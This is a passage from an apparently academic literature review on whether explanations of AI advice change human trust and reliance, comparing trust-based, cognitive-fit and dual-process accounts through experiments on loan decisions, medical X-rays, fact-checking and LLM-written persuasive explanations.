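Many explanations probably belong in the second column. Software that computes feature weights produces equally tidy weights whether the recommendation is right or wrong. In the loan example, the weights look no different when the credit file is out of date. A language model can write a fluent rationale for either answer. If fluency alone makes advice seem sound, even an explanation with no real content could increase reliance.

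The table also suggests a defence of the strict trust account against Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, in which reliance changed but average trust did not. Half the advice was wrong. If explanations had raised trust in the right half and lowered it in the wrong half by the same amount, a questionnaire about the classifier as a whole would have shown no change. This defence fits the results only partly, because participants with explanations did not become noticeably better at resisting wrong advice. A defender of the account would also have to measure trust case by case and predict in advance where it will rise and fall.

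### Do explanations raise trust?

The broadest evidence on whether explanations raise trust comes from *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. Atf and Lewis found an average correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). They call this "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results. "Weak" is the better word, since a correlation of that size means that explainability and trust share about 4% of their variance.

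The studies' results also vary more than chance would produce, with about 78% of the variation between them reflecting real differences. From the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in most settings would lie between zero and 0.4. Explanations seem to go with more trust fairly often, but designers can't rely on this. Everett and colleagues describe the evidence on whether interpretable systems earn more trust as mixed.

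Even the modest average correlation may overstate how much explanations increase trust. Atf and Lewis treat explainability as a cause of trust, but they pooled correlations from studies on subjects ranging from data governance to interface design, and two thirds of the studies measured trust with surveys and questionnaires. When one questionnaire asks people how explainable a system is and how much they trust it, those who like the system will tend to rate it highly on both. An experiment that randomly assigns who gets explanations avoids this problem.

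Questionnaires also mix perceived trustworthiness with trust. Schlicker and colleagues point out that a widely used trust scale combines items on whether the system has integrity, whether the person can trust it and whether she is familiar with it into a single score. In this theory, perceived integrity is a cause of trust, so the combined score cannot show whether one leads to the other. Mayer and colleagues insisted in 1995 that a full test must measure the causes of trust, trust itself and the resulting behaviour separately.

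### Does trust lead to reliance?

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested several parts of the chain together in *Show me the evidence*. They asked 208 people recruited online to assess eight claims with the help of a language model, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as went into building it. For each claim, participants saw the AI's true-or-false verdict, its certainty as a percentage, and two boxes they could click to read the evidence it had used. Half of the verdicts were wrong. One group also saw a rationale for the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain. A control group instead saw a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research.

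| | No explanation | Rationale for the verdict | Explanation of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right predictions | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong predictions | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| d′ | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| c | −0.12 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

The last two rows, calculated from the group averages, show hardly any difference in discrimination. Participants shown the rationale made slightly more use of both right and wrong predictions, as the trust account would predict for an explanation that looks equally good beside both. But the differences between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and the explanations did not measurably change trust either. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that explanations raise trust.

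It gives more support to the link between trust and reliance. Participants who reported more trust in the AI used more of its predictions (r = 0.425), and differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. This correlation is much stronger than the one Atf and Lewis found between explainability and trust. It is based on the total amount of advice people followed, so it doesn't show whether those who trusted the AI more were better at choosing which advice to follow. In the hotel-review experiment, people with more trust accepted more of both the correct and the incorrect advice, which suggests that general trust mostly affects how willing people are to follow advice.

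Warren and colleagues asked about trust after the eight decisions, so the causal order is uncertain. People may have followed the AI because they trusted it, or reported trust because they had just followed it several times. Reading the evidence could also have influenced both their trust and their decision to follow the AI. One participant said the AI seemed less trustworthy when its verdict contradicted the evidence, but that contradiction would also have been a good reason not to use the prediction.

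The paper also reports negative correlations between trust and following the AI within each of the three groups, from −0.17 to −0.35. Since the groups barely differed in trust or in how often they followed the AI, these figures are inconsistent with a clearly positive correlation overall. They average −0.29, exactly the correlation the paper reports between trust and use of the evidence, so they are probably mislabelled.

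Participants who trusted the AI less were more likely to say that they had based their decisions on the evidence (r = −0.29), while those who trusted it more were more likely to mention its explanations (r = 0.26). Low trust may have led participants to check the evidence. One wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". It is just as plausible that reading the evidence lowered their trust, because anyone who read it carefully had a good chance of discovering that half the predictions were wrong. Either way, people with little trust used the evidence as another source of information instead of simply rejecting the advice.

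Explanations also reduced how much evidence people read. Participants in the control group opened all the evidence documents 83% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw a rationale and 55% for those who saw an explanation of uncertainty. Trust did not measurably change. Perhaps participants took the explanations as summaries and felt less need for the originals. The result doesn't refute the strict trust account, because reading less evidence is not the same as relying more on the AI, but the account has no obvious way to explain it.

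Warren and colleagues balanced the displayed certainty against correctness, so a high percentage did not make a prediction more likely to be right. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones. They had no way of knowing that the percentage was uninformative here, and with many real systems it would have been informative. In Schlicker and colleagues' terms, the displayed certainty was available and people detected it, but it was not a relevant cue.

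If explanations and trust correlate at 0.196, trust and following the AI's advice correlate at 0.425, and nothing else connects explanations with following, then explanations and following should correlate at only about 0.08. An experiment with two equal groups would need roughly 1,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different kinds of study and may not reflect cause and effect. Still, it suggests that a null result from about 70 people per group is weak evidence against the trust account, and that when an explanation changes reliance a lot, something besides trust is probably contributing.

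### Stakes and time pressure

A loan officer who trusts the software with €12,000 loans may still read the whole file herself when a company asks to borrow €2 million. If she has 40 applications to finish by Friday, she may accept recommendations from software she thinks is poor. If stakes and time pressure can change how much people rely on software without changing how much they trust it, it is unclear how much trust explains reliance.

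Mayer and colleagues proposed that a person compares her trust with the risk she perceives in the situation, and takes the risk only if her trust is greater. Schlicker and colleagues turn this into two thresholds. A person who sees enough signs of trustworthiness to pass the first is willing to be vulnerable to the system. The second determines whether she acts on that willingness, and it rises with larger possible losses and falls with larger possible benefits. The officer trusts the software equally for both loans, but the larger loan raises the threshold for acting on that trust.

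This reply can be tested by raising the stakes, which should change how much advice people follow but not their trust ratings. If an experimenter doesn't fix or measure the stakes, however, a shift in the threshold can explain any gap between trust and behaviour, so the theory rules out little.

Schlicker and colleagues' reply on time pressure is less satisfying. They say that behaviour under time pressure may look like trusting behaviour when it really reflects the situation. Mayer and colleagues said much the same about an employee who cooperates with a colleague he distrusts because he knows that their manager would punish any betrayal. That is reasonable as a definition, but it excludes the awkward cases from the theory. A record of accepted recommendations doesn't show which ones the officer accepted out of trust and which because time was short. Schlicker and colleagues also list time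 pressure among the things that can keep people from noticing cues. If it does, it should reduce discrimination, whereas higher stakes should mainly move the cut-off.

Everett and colleagues describe gaps between trust and behaviour in both directions. People often say they trust an AI system but don't use it, which fits the idea of a higher threshold for action. In one cross-cultural study, however, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgments by similar amounts after advice from either. High stakes can't explain that result, because they should make people more cautious about following advice they distrust. An experiment that held trust constant while varying the explanation would test the strict account more directly than these comparisons do.

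The two thresholds also depend on the assumption that following the AI is the risky option. That is true when the alternative is safe, as doing more research was in Warren and colleagues' experiment. It is less clear for the loan officer. If she overrides the software's recommendation to refuse a loan, the applicant may default and her manager may blame her. If she follows it, nobody will ever know whether the applicant would have repaid. Higher stakes could therefore make her follow the software more often, even if she trusts it very little.

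## Cognitive-fit accounts

Cognitive-fit accounts concern whether an explanation gives a person information in a form she can use, rather than what she thinks of the AI, which is the subject of trust accounts. A loan officer may have a sound opinion of the software and still follow bad advice because the explanation answers a different question from the one she has to settle.

### From graphs and tables to explanations

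Iris Vessey, an information systems researcher, proposed cognitive fit theory in 1991 to settle an old dispute about whether people solve problems better with graphs or tables. Experiments had supported both sides. Vessey argued that which is better depends on the task. Graphs suit spatial tasks, which are about relationships in the data, such as whether withdrawals from an account grew faster than deposits. Tables suit symbolic tasks, which need exact values, such as how much the customer withdrew in March.

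The theory centres on the person's mental representation, her working version of the problem, which she builds partly from the task and partly from the presentation. If both emphasise the same kind of information, she can solve the problem with what she sees, and there is "no need to transform the mental representation", as Vessey writes in a passage quoted on TheorizeIt's online reference page *Cognitive fit theory*. If they emphasise different kinds, she has to translate, for instance by estimating a figure from the height of a bar. Translating takes effort and causes errors, so she becomes slower and less accurate.

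The same parts appear when the presentation is an AI explanation:

| Part of the theory | Bank account data | Loan software |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Find March's withdrawals | Find out whether the advice depends on an outdated debt figure |
| Presentation | Table or graph | Feature weights, similar cases, counterfactual or rationale |
| Mental representation | A list of amounts, or a line that rises and falls | A sum of factors, or a resemblance to earlier customers |
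| Performance | Speed and accuracy of the answer | Speed and accuracy of the answer |

Feature weights suit this task because the officer can subtract the 14 points for existing debts from 31% and get 17%, which is below the bank's limit. If she saw similar cases instead, she would have to guess how much the debts mattered. Similar cases would suit her better if she wanted to know whether customers like this one usually repay.

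The comparison with graphs and tables is imperfect because feature weights and similar cases contain different facts. *Decision making with visualizations* reproduces the displays from an early test of the theory, which show the same year of deposits and withdrawals as a graph and as a table. Since the amounts are identical, a difference in performance must come from the form. But if the officer does better with feature weights than with similar cases, the cases may have lacked information she needed rather than presented it awkwardly.

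### The crossover and the translation cost

The distinctive prediction of task fit is a crossover, in which format A beats format B on one task but loses to it on another. If A were simply the better format, it would win on both.

*Cognitive Fit* (Vessey and Galletta, 1991) tested the theory on 128 MBA students. They performed markedly better on symbolic tasks when the format matched the task. This is only half of a crossover, which also requires better performance with graphs than with tables on spatial tasks. The students preferred tables to graphs and symbolic problems to spatial ones, and Vessey and Galletta concluded that designers should study the tasks instead of giving managers the displays they ask for. A later replication, *The Importance of Cognitive Fit in Mobile Information Systems*, found roughly the same results on a mobile device, but crowded screens and text entry mattered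 far more than fit.

Whether maps or tables led to more accurate decisions depended on the task. Dennis and Carte (1998), in *Using Geographical Information Systems for Decision Making*, gave people either a map or a table. On a task that depended on which areas bordered each other, people with maps were faster and more accurate. On a task where the areas had no such relationship, people with maps were less accurate but still faster. If the mismatch had made them translate the map into numbers, they should have been slower. Dennis and Carte explain that few people bothered to recover the exact numbers from the map. They apparently chose to save the effort and accept a rougher answer. That possibility is central to accounts based on effort and reward.

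Researchers had used the theory in more than 50 papers by 2018 but had seldom measured the cognitive effort it depends on. In *Task-Representation Fit's Impact on Cognitive Effort*, Bačić and Henry (2018) measured it in 68 participants. A good match between task and representation reduced effort only on the more complex tasks. Greater effort made people slower but not less accurate. This is stronger evidence that translation slows people down than that it causes errors, though a sample of 68 may be too small to rule out a modest effect on accuracy. The results also suggest that the form of an explanation will matter little when the decision is easy.

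### Three kinds of fit

So far, fit has meant a match between presentation and task. Two other ideas share the name, and they lead to different predictions.

One kind of fit is between an explanation and the user's own reasons. An experienced loan officer might refuse an application because of a missed payment. An explanation that mentions the missed payment fits her reasoning, while one that mentions the applicant's postcode does not, even if both describe the software accurately. In *User acceptance of knowledge-based system recommendations*, Giboney, Brown and colleagues (2015) studied this kind of fit in lie detection, a task that matters at border controls and that people get right only about half the time. They compared two theories. Cognitive fit theory predicts that people will be more influenced by a fitting explanation and will evaluate it faster. Person-environment fit, a theory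 about how well people and their surroundings suit each other, predicts that they will spend more time on it.

The results partly supported each theory. Explanations with better cognitive fit influenced people more, but people also spent longer on them. The extra time is hard to reconcile with the idea that fit works by reducing mental effort. People may engage more with reasons they recognise.

The extra influence isn't necessarily good either. If people detect lies at close to chance, the reasons they rely on are poor guides to who is lying. An explanation that repeats those reasons could make people accept more advice without helping them distinguish right advice from wrong.

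The other idea is that an explanation should fit how abstractly the user is thinking. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (Mahmud, 2025) takes this idea from construal-level theory in psychology, which distinguishes concrete thinking about details from abstract thinking about purposes. An explanation of how the software reached its answer should suit someone thinking concretely (for example, that it added 14 points for debts and 6 for a missed payment, then compared the total with the limit). An explanation of why it reached that answer should suit someone thinking abstractly (for example, that the bank avoids loans that would leave a customer with no margin for a setback).

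Mahmud predicts that people will find matched explanations more informative, useful and persuasive, and that the strength of the effect will depend on how familiar they are with the AI and whether they feel the data belong to them. Mahmud proposes online experiments to test this but has no results yet. The experiments would measure perceived quality, so even clear support for the predictions would not show whether people make better decisions. Vessey and Galletta's students preferred tables in general, which shows why perceived quality and decision quality can differ.

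The best explanation for a person can also depend on which of the three kinds of fit is used to choose it. An officer who thinks in terms of earlier customers may prefer to see similar cases even when her task is to isolate the effect of one debt, for which she needs the weights. Vessey and Galletta examined a similar conflict by varying people's problem-solving skills as well as the format. They found that matching the format to the task had a large effect and that matching the skills added little.

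### What happens when the presentation is an explanation

*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) is one of the broadest comparisons of explanation types. Herm recruited 271 medical students and analysed the answers of 246. Each student looked at six chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had COVID-19. One X-ray had no explanation, and the other five each had a different type. The explanations came from a neural network that had classified 96% of its validation images correctly.

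| Explanation | Median effort (1 to 7) | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 seconds |
| How the network works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 seconds |
| Counterfactual | 5 | 65% | 50 seconds |
| Similar images | 4 | 68% | 60 seconds |
| Why it did not give the other answer | 3 | 81% | 39 seconds |
| Feature-based (relevant area outlined) | 2 | 87% | 35 seconds |

These differences are much larger than usual in this field, where an explanation typically adds about a percentage point. Part of the reason may be that the students were guessing when they had no help. The network was highly accurate, so anything that let them infer its answer would have raised their scores, whether or not the format suited their thinking. Some of the differences may also come from the images, because each condition used only two X-rays, one of a healthy patient and one of an infected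 patient, although Herm asked a physician to check that they were equally difficult.

Herm reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy. It appears to compare the seven points of the effort scale with the share of correct answers at each point. Such a correlation is weak evidence of how closely one student's effort predicts whether she gets an image right. It also doesn't show that effort caused the errors, because the explanations that took the least effort may also have revealed the most about the correct answer.

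The bigger problem for the theory is that Herm used only one task. Outlining the relevant area may suit X-rays in particular, or it may be the best kind of explanation for every task. Only testing a second task could show which is true.

*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) gives a hint from a different task. In the study, 288 people each decided eight loan applications with various kinds of AI assistance. Feature-based explanations, which had clearly worked best on X-rays, did not improve accuracy over the other kinds of assistance. Counterfactuals, which Herm's students found tiring, reduced mental load and increased reliance, especially when the AI was right, but people rated them as less understandable.

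Cognitive fit could explain this reversal. A loan application has a few named quantities, and "€4,000 less debt" is easy to imagine, whereas a counterfactual X-ray requires the viewer to imagine changes to patches of an image. Herm suspected that counterfactuals would be less demanding with fewer features. But the two studies also differed in participants, design and the quality of the AI, and no one predicted the reversal.

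In *Task-Driven Explanation Strategies*, Wang, Dai and Jin (2026) looked for a crossover. They ran two behavioural experiments, with 293 and 323 people, and two electroencephalography (EEG) experiments, with 51 and 47 people. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Example-based explanations improved performance in decision-making tasks, and feature-based explanations improved it in creative tasks. The EEG experiments reproduced both results.

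Wang and colleagues argue that the type of explanation that helps depends on the kind of thinking a task requires. In their account, examples reduce mental load and so support the systematic thinking that decisions need, while features stimulate the looser, divergent thinking that creative work needs. They infer the lower load from activity in the theta band, a slow brain rhythm, and the divergent thinking from a drop in the faster alpha rhythm. The behavioural result is more convincing than the brain evidence. Alpha activity also drops during many other kinds of demanding mental work, so the drop alone doesn't show that people were thinking divergently.

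Comparisons between examples and features also suffer from unequal information. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) discusses two earlier studies that seem to contradict each other, with Chen and colleagues' results favouring examples and Prinster and colleagues' favouring features. Chen's participants saw several examples and whether the AI had been right on each, so they could learn where it tended to fail. Prinster's participants could not learn this because they saw only one similar case. The examples in Chen's study therefore gave more information than those in Prinster's, a difference that might be mistaken for a crossover between tasks if both are simply labelled "examples".

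### How a reasoning model chooses a strategy

Knowing how people reason with each explanation format would let researchers predict which one will fit. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) presents CoXAM, a computer model of this reasoning. It covers weights and rules, two formats that explain an AI's behaviour across all cases. Weights assign each attribute a number to multiply it by, and the sum of the products determines the answer. Rules form a decision tree, a flowchart that compares one attribute at a time with a cut-off.

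The researchers first asked 24 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's answers from six attributes of a wine or a mushroom. Given weights, some students multiplied each value by its weight and roughly added up the results. Others skipped the arithmetic and went by impressions, for instance that the mushroom is very wide and that width counts towards Type 1. Given rules, students followed the decision tree from the top. CoXAM chooses among these three strategies.

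1. **Recall.** If the explanation is not on the screen, the model has to remember it. Each weight, and each part of the tree, is a separate memory. Frequent and recent use strengthens a memory, and the model retrieves it only if its strength exceeds a threshold that varies between people.

2. **Evidence.** Each strategy turns what the model has read or remembered into a number *e*, the strength of the evidence for one answer. For rough arithmetic, *e* is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. Contributions of +6, −2 and −1 give 3/9, or 0.33, because they pull in different directions. Contributions of +6, +2 and +1 give 1.

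3. **Choice and time.** The model treats deciding as the gradual accumulation of noisy evidence up to a boundary. If *a* is the effort it invests and *v* the person's mental noise, the probability of choosing the answer that the evidence favours is

 P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*ae* / *v*²))

 and the expected deciding time is (*a*/*e*) · tanh(*ae*/*v*²). With *a* and *v* both at 1, the mixed evidence above yields the favoured answer 66% of the time and the consistent evidence 88%. Doubling the effort on the mixed case raises 66% to 79% but takes more than three times as long. The model adds one second for each item it reads and two for each explicit calculation, and it answers at random in 5% of cases.

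4. **Value.** The value of a strategy is V = U − γT, where U is the probability of a correct answer, T the total time in seconds and γ the cost the person attaches to each second.

5. **Selection.** A small neural network, the controller, picks the strategy, the effort and which attributes to consider. It has learned by trial and error on four other datasets to earn a high V, and it takes account of how well and how quickly each strategy has worked so far.

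The simulated results for wine show the trade-off between accuracy and time. With the explanation visible, going by impressions of the weights is right 75.5% of the time and takes 11.2 seconds, while following the tree is right 72.1% of the time and takes 8.7 seconds. Going by impressions has the higher value at γ = 0.01 (0.643 versus 0.634), but following the tree does at γ = 0.02 (0.547 versus 0.531). When the model had access to both formats, it mostly followed the tree, even for wine. The format people use most may therefore differ from the one that would make them most accurate.

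### Wine and mushrooms

Rawshan and colleagues then tested 340 people online, after excluding another 300 who failed questions about how the interface worked. Some participants received weights, some rules, and some a mixture. Each participant predicted the AI's answer in 40 cases, with feedback, and then tried to reverse its answer in 40 more by changing a single attribute. The explanation was visible in only some cases. The attributes in the wine data combined almost linearly, so a weighted sum described them well, while the mushroom data were less linear.

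| Test | Weights | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wine: predicting the AI, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Wine: reversing the AI's answer | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Mushrooms: predicting the AI, explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |

Weights did better with wine and rules with mushrooms, as fit theory would suggest. But weights helped people predict the AI better on wine when they worked from memory, while rules had the advantage on mushrooms when people could see the explanation. With the rules visible, people predicted the AI correctly on 74.8% of wines, and the researchers reported no significant advantage for weights. They reported only differences with p below 0.005, so a smaller advantage may exist. When people tried to reverse the AI's answer on mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. The gap between formats depends on the data, which makes this an interaction, but the results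 do not show a clear crossover under the same conditions.

Two datasets are also too few to show that linearity was responsible. The mushroom tree had two fewer end points than the wine tree, which would make its rules easier to follow whether or not the data were linear.

The model's results point to a possible explanation for the differences. Its rough arithmetic was right on 48% of wines, no better than guessing, because the large values made the sums difficult, while going by impressions was right on 73%. On mushrooms, arithmetic did better, at 63% compared with 53% for impressions. People given weights may therefore be using either strategy, and whether the format fits depends on which one the numbers make workable. Decision trees are harder to use from memory than impressions, which depend much less on exact recall, because forgetting a cut-off or branch can make the rest of the path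 useless.

Reversing the AI's answer was harder than predicting it. In about 43% of the cases with rules, CoXAM repeated a change it had used before. This strategy was quick but the least successful, working in 21% to 33% of attempts.

### Fit and circularity

A defender of cognitive fit can say that examples fit a task whenever they improve performance on it, and blame a poor fit whenever they don't. No result could count against the theory unless something other than performance determines what fits.

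This objection mostly doesn't apply to research on graphs and tables, because anyone can see beforehand that a question about March's withdrawals calls for an exact number. Explanations have no comparable classification. Wang and colleagues argue that examples support systematic thinking. One could argue just as plausibly that feature weights do, since they list the factors to consider, and that examples invite a quick judgement of resemblance. If feature weights had led to better decisions, this second account would have explained the result.

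Loose definitions make the problem worse. Chin, Perera and Boell (2024), in *Beware of Conceptual Ambiguity*, show that researchers use "fit" in two incompatible ways: as a moderator, where the effect of the format depends on the task, and as a mediator, a state that the format and the task produce and that affects performance. The two versions need different statistical tests and lead to different results, so a researcher who hasn't chosen one in advance has two chances of finding support for the theory.

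One way to avoid this circularity is to measure mental effort. *Evaluating effectiveness of information visualizations using cognitive fit theory* (2020) describes an EEG study in which an index of mental load was lower when the display matched the problem. Results from questionnaires, response times and accuracy were consistent with this. This shows that a match, classified in advance, affects mental effort as well as performance. But Bačić and Henry found that effort did not affect accuracy, which leaves in doubt the theory's last step, that lower effort improves performance.

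CoXAM offers another answer. It takes its strategies from what people said while reasoning, not from how well they scored, and researchers can run each strategy on a new dataset to see how often it succeeds. In principle, they can then predict which format should lead to the best performance before testing any participants. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, similarly use a related model to form hypotheses about explanations that would be costly to test on people.

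So far, the evidence for CoXAM mostly shows that it fits past data. The researchers fitted three parameters to each participant's 40 predictions, then simulated the same participants. Simulated and actual accuracies correlated at 0.91 across 12 conditions, and at 0.72 for attempts to reverse the AI's answer. This is impressive as a description, but a model fitted to a set of answers should be expected to reproduce their average. Agreement was more modest for individual predictions. The published likelihoods imply that CoXAM assigned a probability of roughly 60% to the answer a participant chose, compared with 50% for guessing. It still achieved a higher likelihood than simpler models, which suggests that its reasoning steps capture something real. Correctly predicting the winner on a third dataset, without refitting any parameters, would address the concern about circularity much better.

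### What an average of zero means

Haag's meta-analysis found no significant difference between explanation types, but pooling tasks could hide such differences if, as cognitive-fit theory predicts, the better type depends on the task. For example, if feature weights were six points better than similar cases on half of all tasks and six points worse on the other half, their average advantage would be zero.

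This defence doesn't work for every version of the theory. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that examples suit decisions in general. If so, examples should have done better in an analysis that covered only decisions, but they did not. Although the estimate is imprecise enough to allow a modest advantage, it doesn't support the broad claim. The result doesn't count against a narrower claim, for example that examples suit decisions about resemblance and weights suit decisions about a single factor.

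Crossovers should also make results for the same type of explanation vary from study to study, and sorting the studies by task should account for much of that variation. A handful of unusual comparisons produced most of the excess variation that Haag found, so large crossovers are probably uncommon among the tasks researchers have tried, perhaps because most of those tasks are similar. The null average effect is therefore weak evidence against task fit, but a fit theorist who appeals to hidden interactions has to predict which tasks go with which formats before the results are in.

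### Good performance at which task?

A loan officer who receives AI advice has to decide whether to lend. She may also want to predict what the software will recommend, or to know whether a recommendation is wrong. An explanation can fit one of these tasks without fitting the others. CoXAM covers only predicting the AI's answer and trying to reverse it. A person could predict every answer, including the errors, without knowing which answers were wrong. Rawshan and colleagues leave joint decisions to future work, and note that the model would then have to represent the person's trust and her beliefs about both the AI and the right answer.

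Fit theory could cover reliance if the task were defined as telling right advice from wrong. It would then predict that a fitting explanation raises d′, but it would also need to specify what form of information suits that task, which Vessey's theory does not do. Vessey's theory predicts how fast and how accurately people solve problems, and accuracy can rise while discrimination disappears, as in the earlier example with explanation A.

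*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* links the match between support and task to how people handle AI errors. The researchers compared forms of support on abstract visual puzzles and on logic problems from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. On the logic problems, explanations written by a language model produced the highest accuracy and the best recovery from errors, ahead of expert-written explanations and probability displays. The researchers conclude that designers should match the form of support to the task. But the experts' explanations were also in words, so a match between verbal explanations and verbal problems can't explain why the language model's did better, and the content or style of the explanations must have mattered too.

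Easy explanations may even make people worse at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. Herm did not measure trust or reliance, but suspected that students over-relied on the simplest explanations and would be misled when the network was wrong. The short answering times fit that suspicion, but students who had understood the image would also have answered quickly. To distinguish over-reliance from understanding, an experimenter would have to show the same easy explanations next to wrong answers.

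## Accounts based on quick and careful thinking

A third family of accounts is based on the suspicion that people mostly don't read explanations or try to use them, contrary to what cognitive-fit accounts assume. For example, a loan officer with 40 applications to finish sees a tidy chart of feature weights, takes it as a sign that the software is reliable, and follows the recommendation. She never looks at which bars are long, which might have shown her that the recommendation depended entirely on an out-of-date debt figure.

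### Two theories from psychology

Dual-process theory divides thinking into two kinds. System 1 is quick, automatic and effortless, and works by rules of thumb. System 2 is slow and deliberate. Because careful thought is tiring and rules of thumb usually work, people rely on System 1 for most decisions, which makes them prone to predictable errors. But quick thinking isn't always worse. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, who applied the theory to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), point out that expertise consists partly of good rules of thumb.

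The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are willing and able to do this take the central route, where strong arguments persuade them and weak ones don't. Everyone else takes the peripheral route and responds to cues such as the speaker's prestige or the length of the message. The quality of the arguments should therefore matter much more to people on the central route.

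An AI explanation can affect reliance through either careful or quick thinking. If the officer weighs its reasons, she may notice that the reasons for a wrong recommendation are weak, and d′ (how well she tells right advice from wrong) will rise. If she notices only that there is an explanation, or that it is long and well written, she will trust the software more in general and follow more of its advice, but d′ will not change.

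### What researchers have observed and what they infer

The argument has several premises, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| People can think quickly or carefully | Borrowed from psychology |
| They seldom study each explanation | Partly observed |
| They take its presence, length or fluency as a sign of competence | Inferred from ratings and choices |
| That impression makes them follow wrong advice | Inferred |
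| Careful thinking would reveal more of the AI's errors | Inferred, and true only if the explanation or the case contains the necessary clues |

The most direct evidence for the second premise comes from a study that went wrong. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants gave a first answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. In one round, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside an explanation. Of the people who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. In about 45% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

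The researchers concede that they hid the instruction too well. They had also put it in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, so participants had little reason to read on. Across the whole study, participants spent about half as long on the advice when it agreed with them as when it didn't. They seem to have saved their attention for disagreements, which is fairly sensible but fails when the person and the AI make the same mistake. Quick decisions weren't careless either. Final answers that took less than two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those that took more than 20, presumably because people spent longer on the hard cases.

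If these premises are right, empty explanations should work nearly as well as real ones, forcing people to think should reduce overreliance, and people who enjoy thinking should benefit more from explanations.

### Empty explanations

The first prediction goes back to an experiment at a library photocopier. The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people about to use the machine to let someone else go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed when the person said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she said "because I have to make copies", which didn't explain why she should go first.

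*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same idea with a simulated nutrition app. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. Another saw "placebic" ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw what the app supposedly calculated from those details, along with a level of certainty.

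| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The median answers to the other trust questions were the same for empty and real explanations. The groups are tiny, so Eiband and colleagues describe the results without statistical tests. A gap of four people to none would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

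The empty explanations also weren't quite empty. One told users that the recommendation would give them "the best result" because the algorithm had calculated it. Although that reason is vacuous, the explanation still promised a benefit that people who saw no explanations weren't promised. All four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad said that they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been acting on the promise. The app's advice was also neither right nor wrong, so the experiment can't show whether empty explanations cause overreliance.

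Other experiments suggest that people react to an explanation's content. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. If people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, weak explanations shouldn't have had this effect.

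*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) tested plausible but meaningless explanations written by ChatGPT. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last, then saw an AI's guesses. Half of them also saw a fluent rationale built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics. Fewer people in this group followed the AI's suggestions, but the group reported more trust in the AI. The difference in behaviour may be due to chance, because the same group had been slower and more accurate before it saw any advice. The trust result is also uncertain, because only 31 people completed the questionnaire. Still, the prediction about empty explanations has so far matched people's ratings better than their decisions.

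### Fluent and persuasive explanations

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, the language-model experiment discussed earlier, also tested how much the style of an explanation matters. Its 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. A quarter of them saw only the AI's prediction. The rest also saw an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

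The researchers had predicted that people would follow the AI more as its explanations became more persuasive. Neutral explanations did raise reliance (p = 0.03), and mildly persuasive ones probably did too (p = 0.09). With extreme persuasion, however, reliance tapered off.

This counts against a simple version of the theory in which more convincing language always produces more compliance. The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, and some participants may have recognised it as an attempt to pressure them. Participants also learned after each case whether they had been right, so they could discover that a confidently worded explanation could come with a wrong prediction.

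The experiment provides less evidence about fluency, because the researchers varied persuasiveness but not fluency. The three kinds of explanation had similar lengths and reading levels, and even the neutral ones gave reasons. Reliance may have risen because the text was fluent, because an explanation was present, or because the reasons were good enough to change someone's mind. To separate these possibilities, a study would need to test a clumsily written version of the same reasons and a fluent version without reasons. The Eurovision rationales were close to fluent text without reasons, and they did not increase reliance. There is therefore little direct evidence that fluency alone increases reliance, though it may well contribute.

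To discourage skimming, the researchers made the explanations appear word by word, and participants couldn't answer until the text was complete. If the theory is right that people rely on wrong advice because they rush, the delay should have reduced that reliance, but much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Perhaps this happened because the AI's prediction was already on the screen, so people spent the delay reading a case for it rather than forming their own view.

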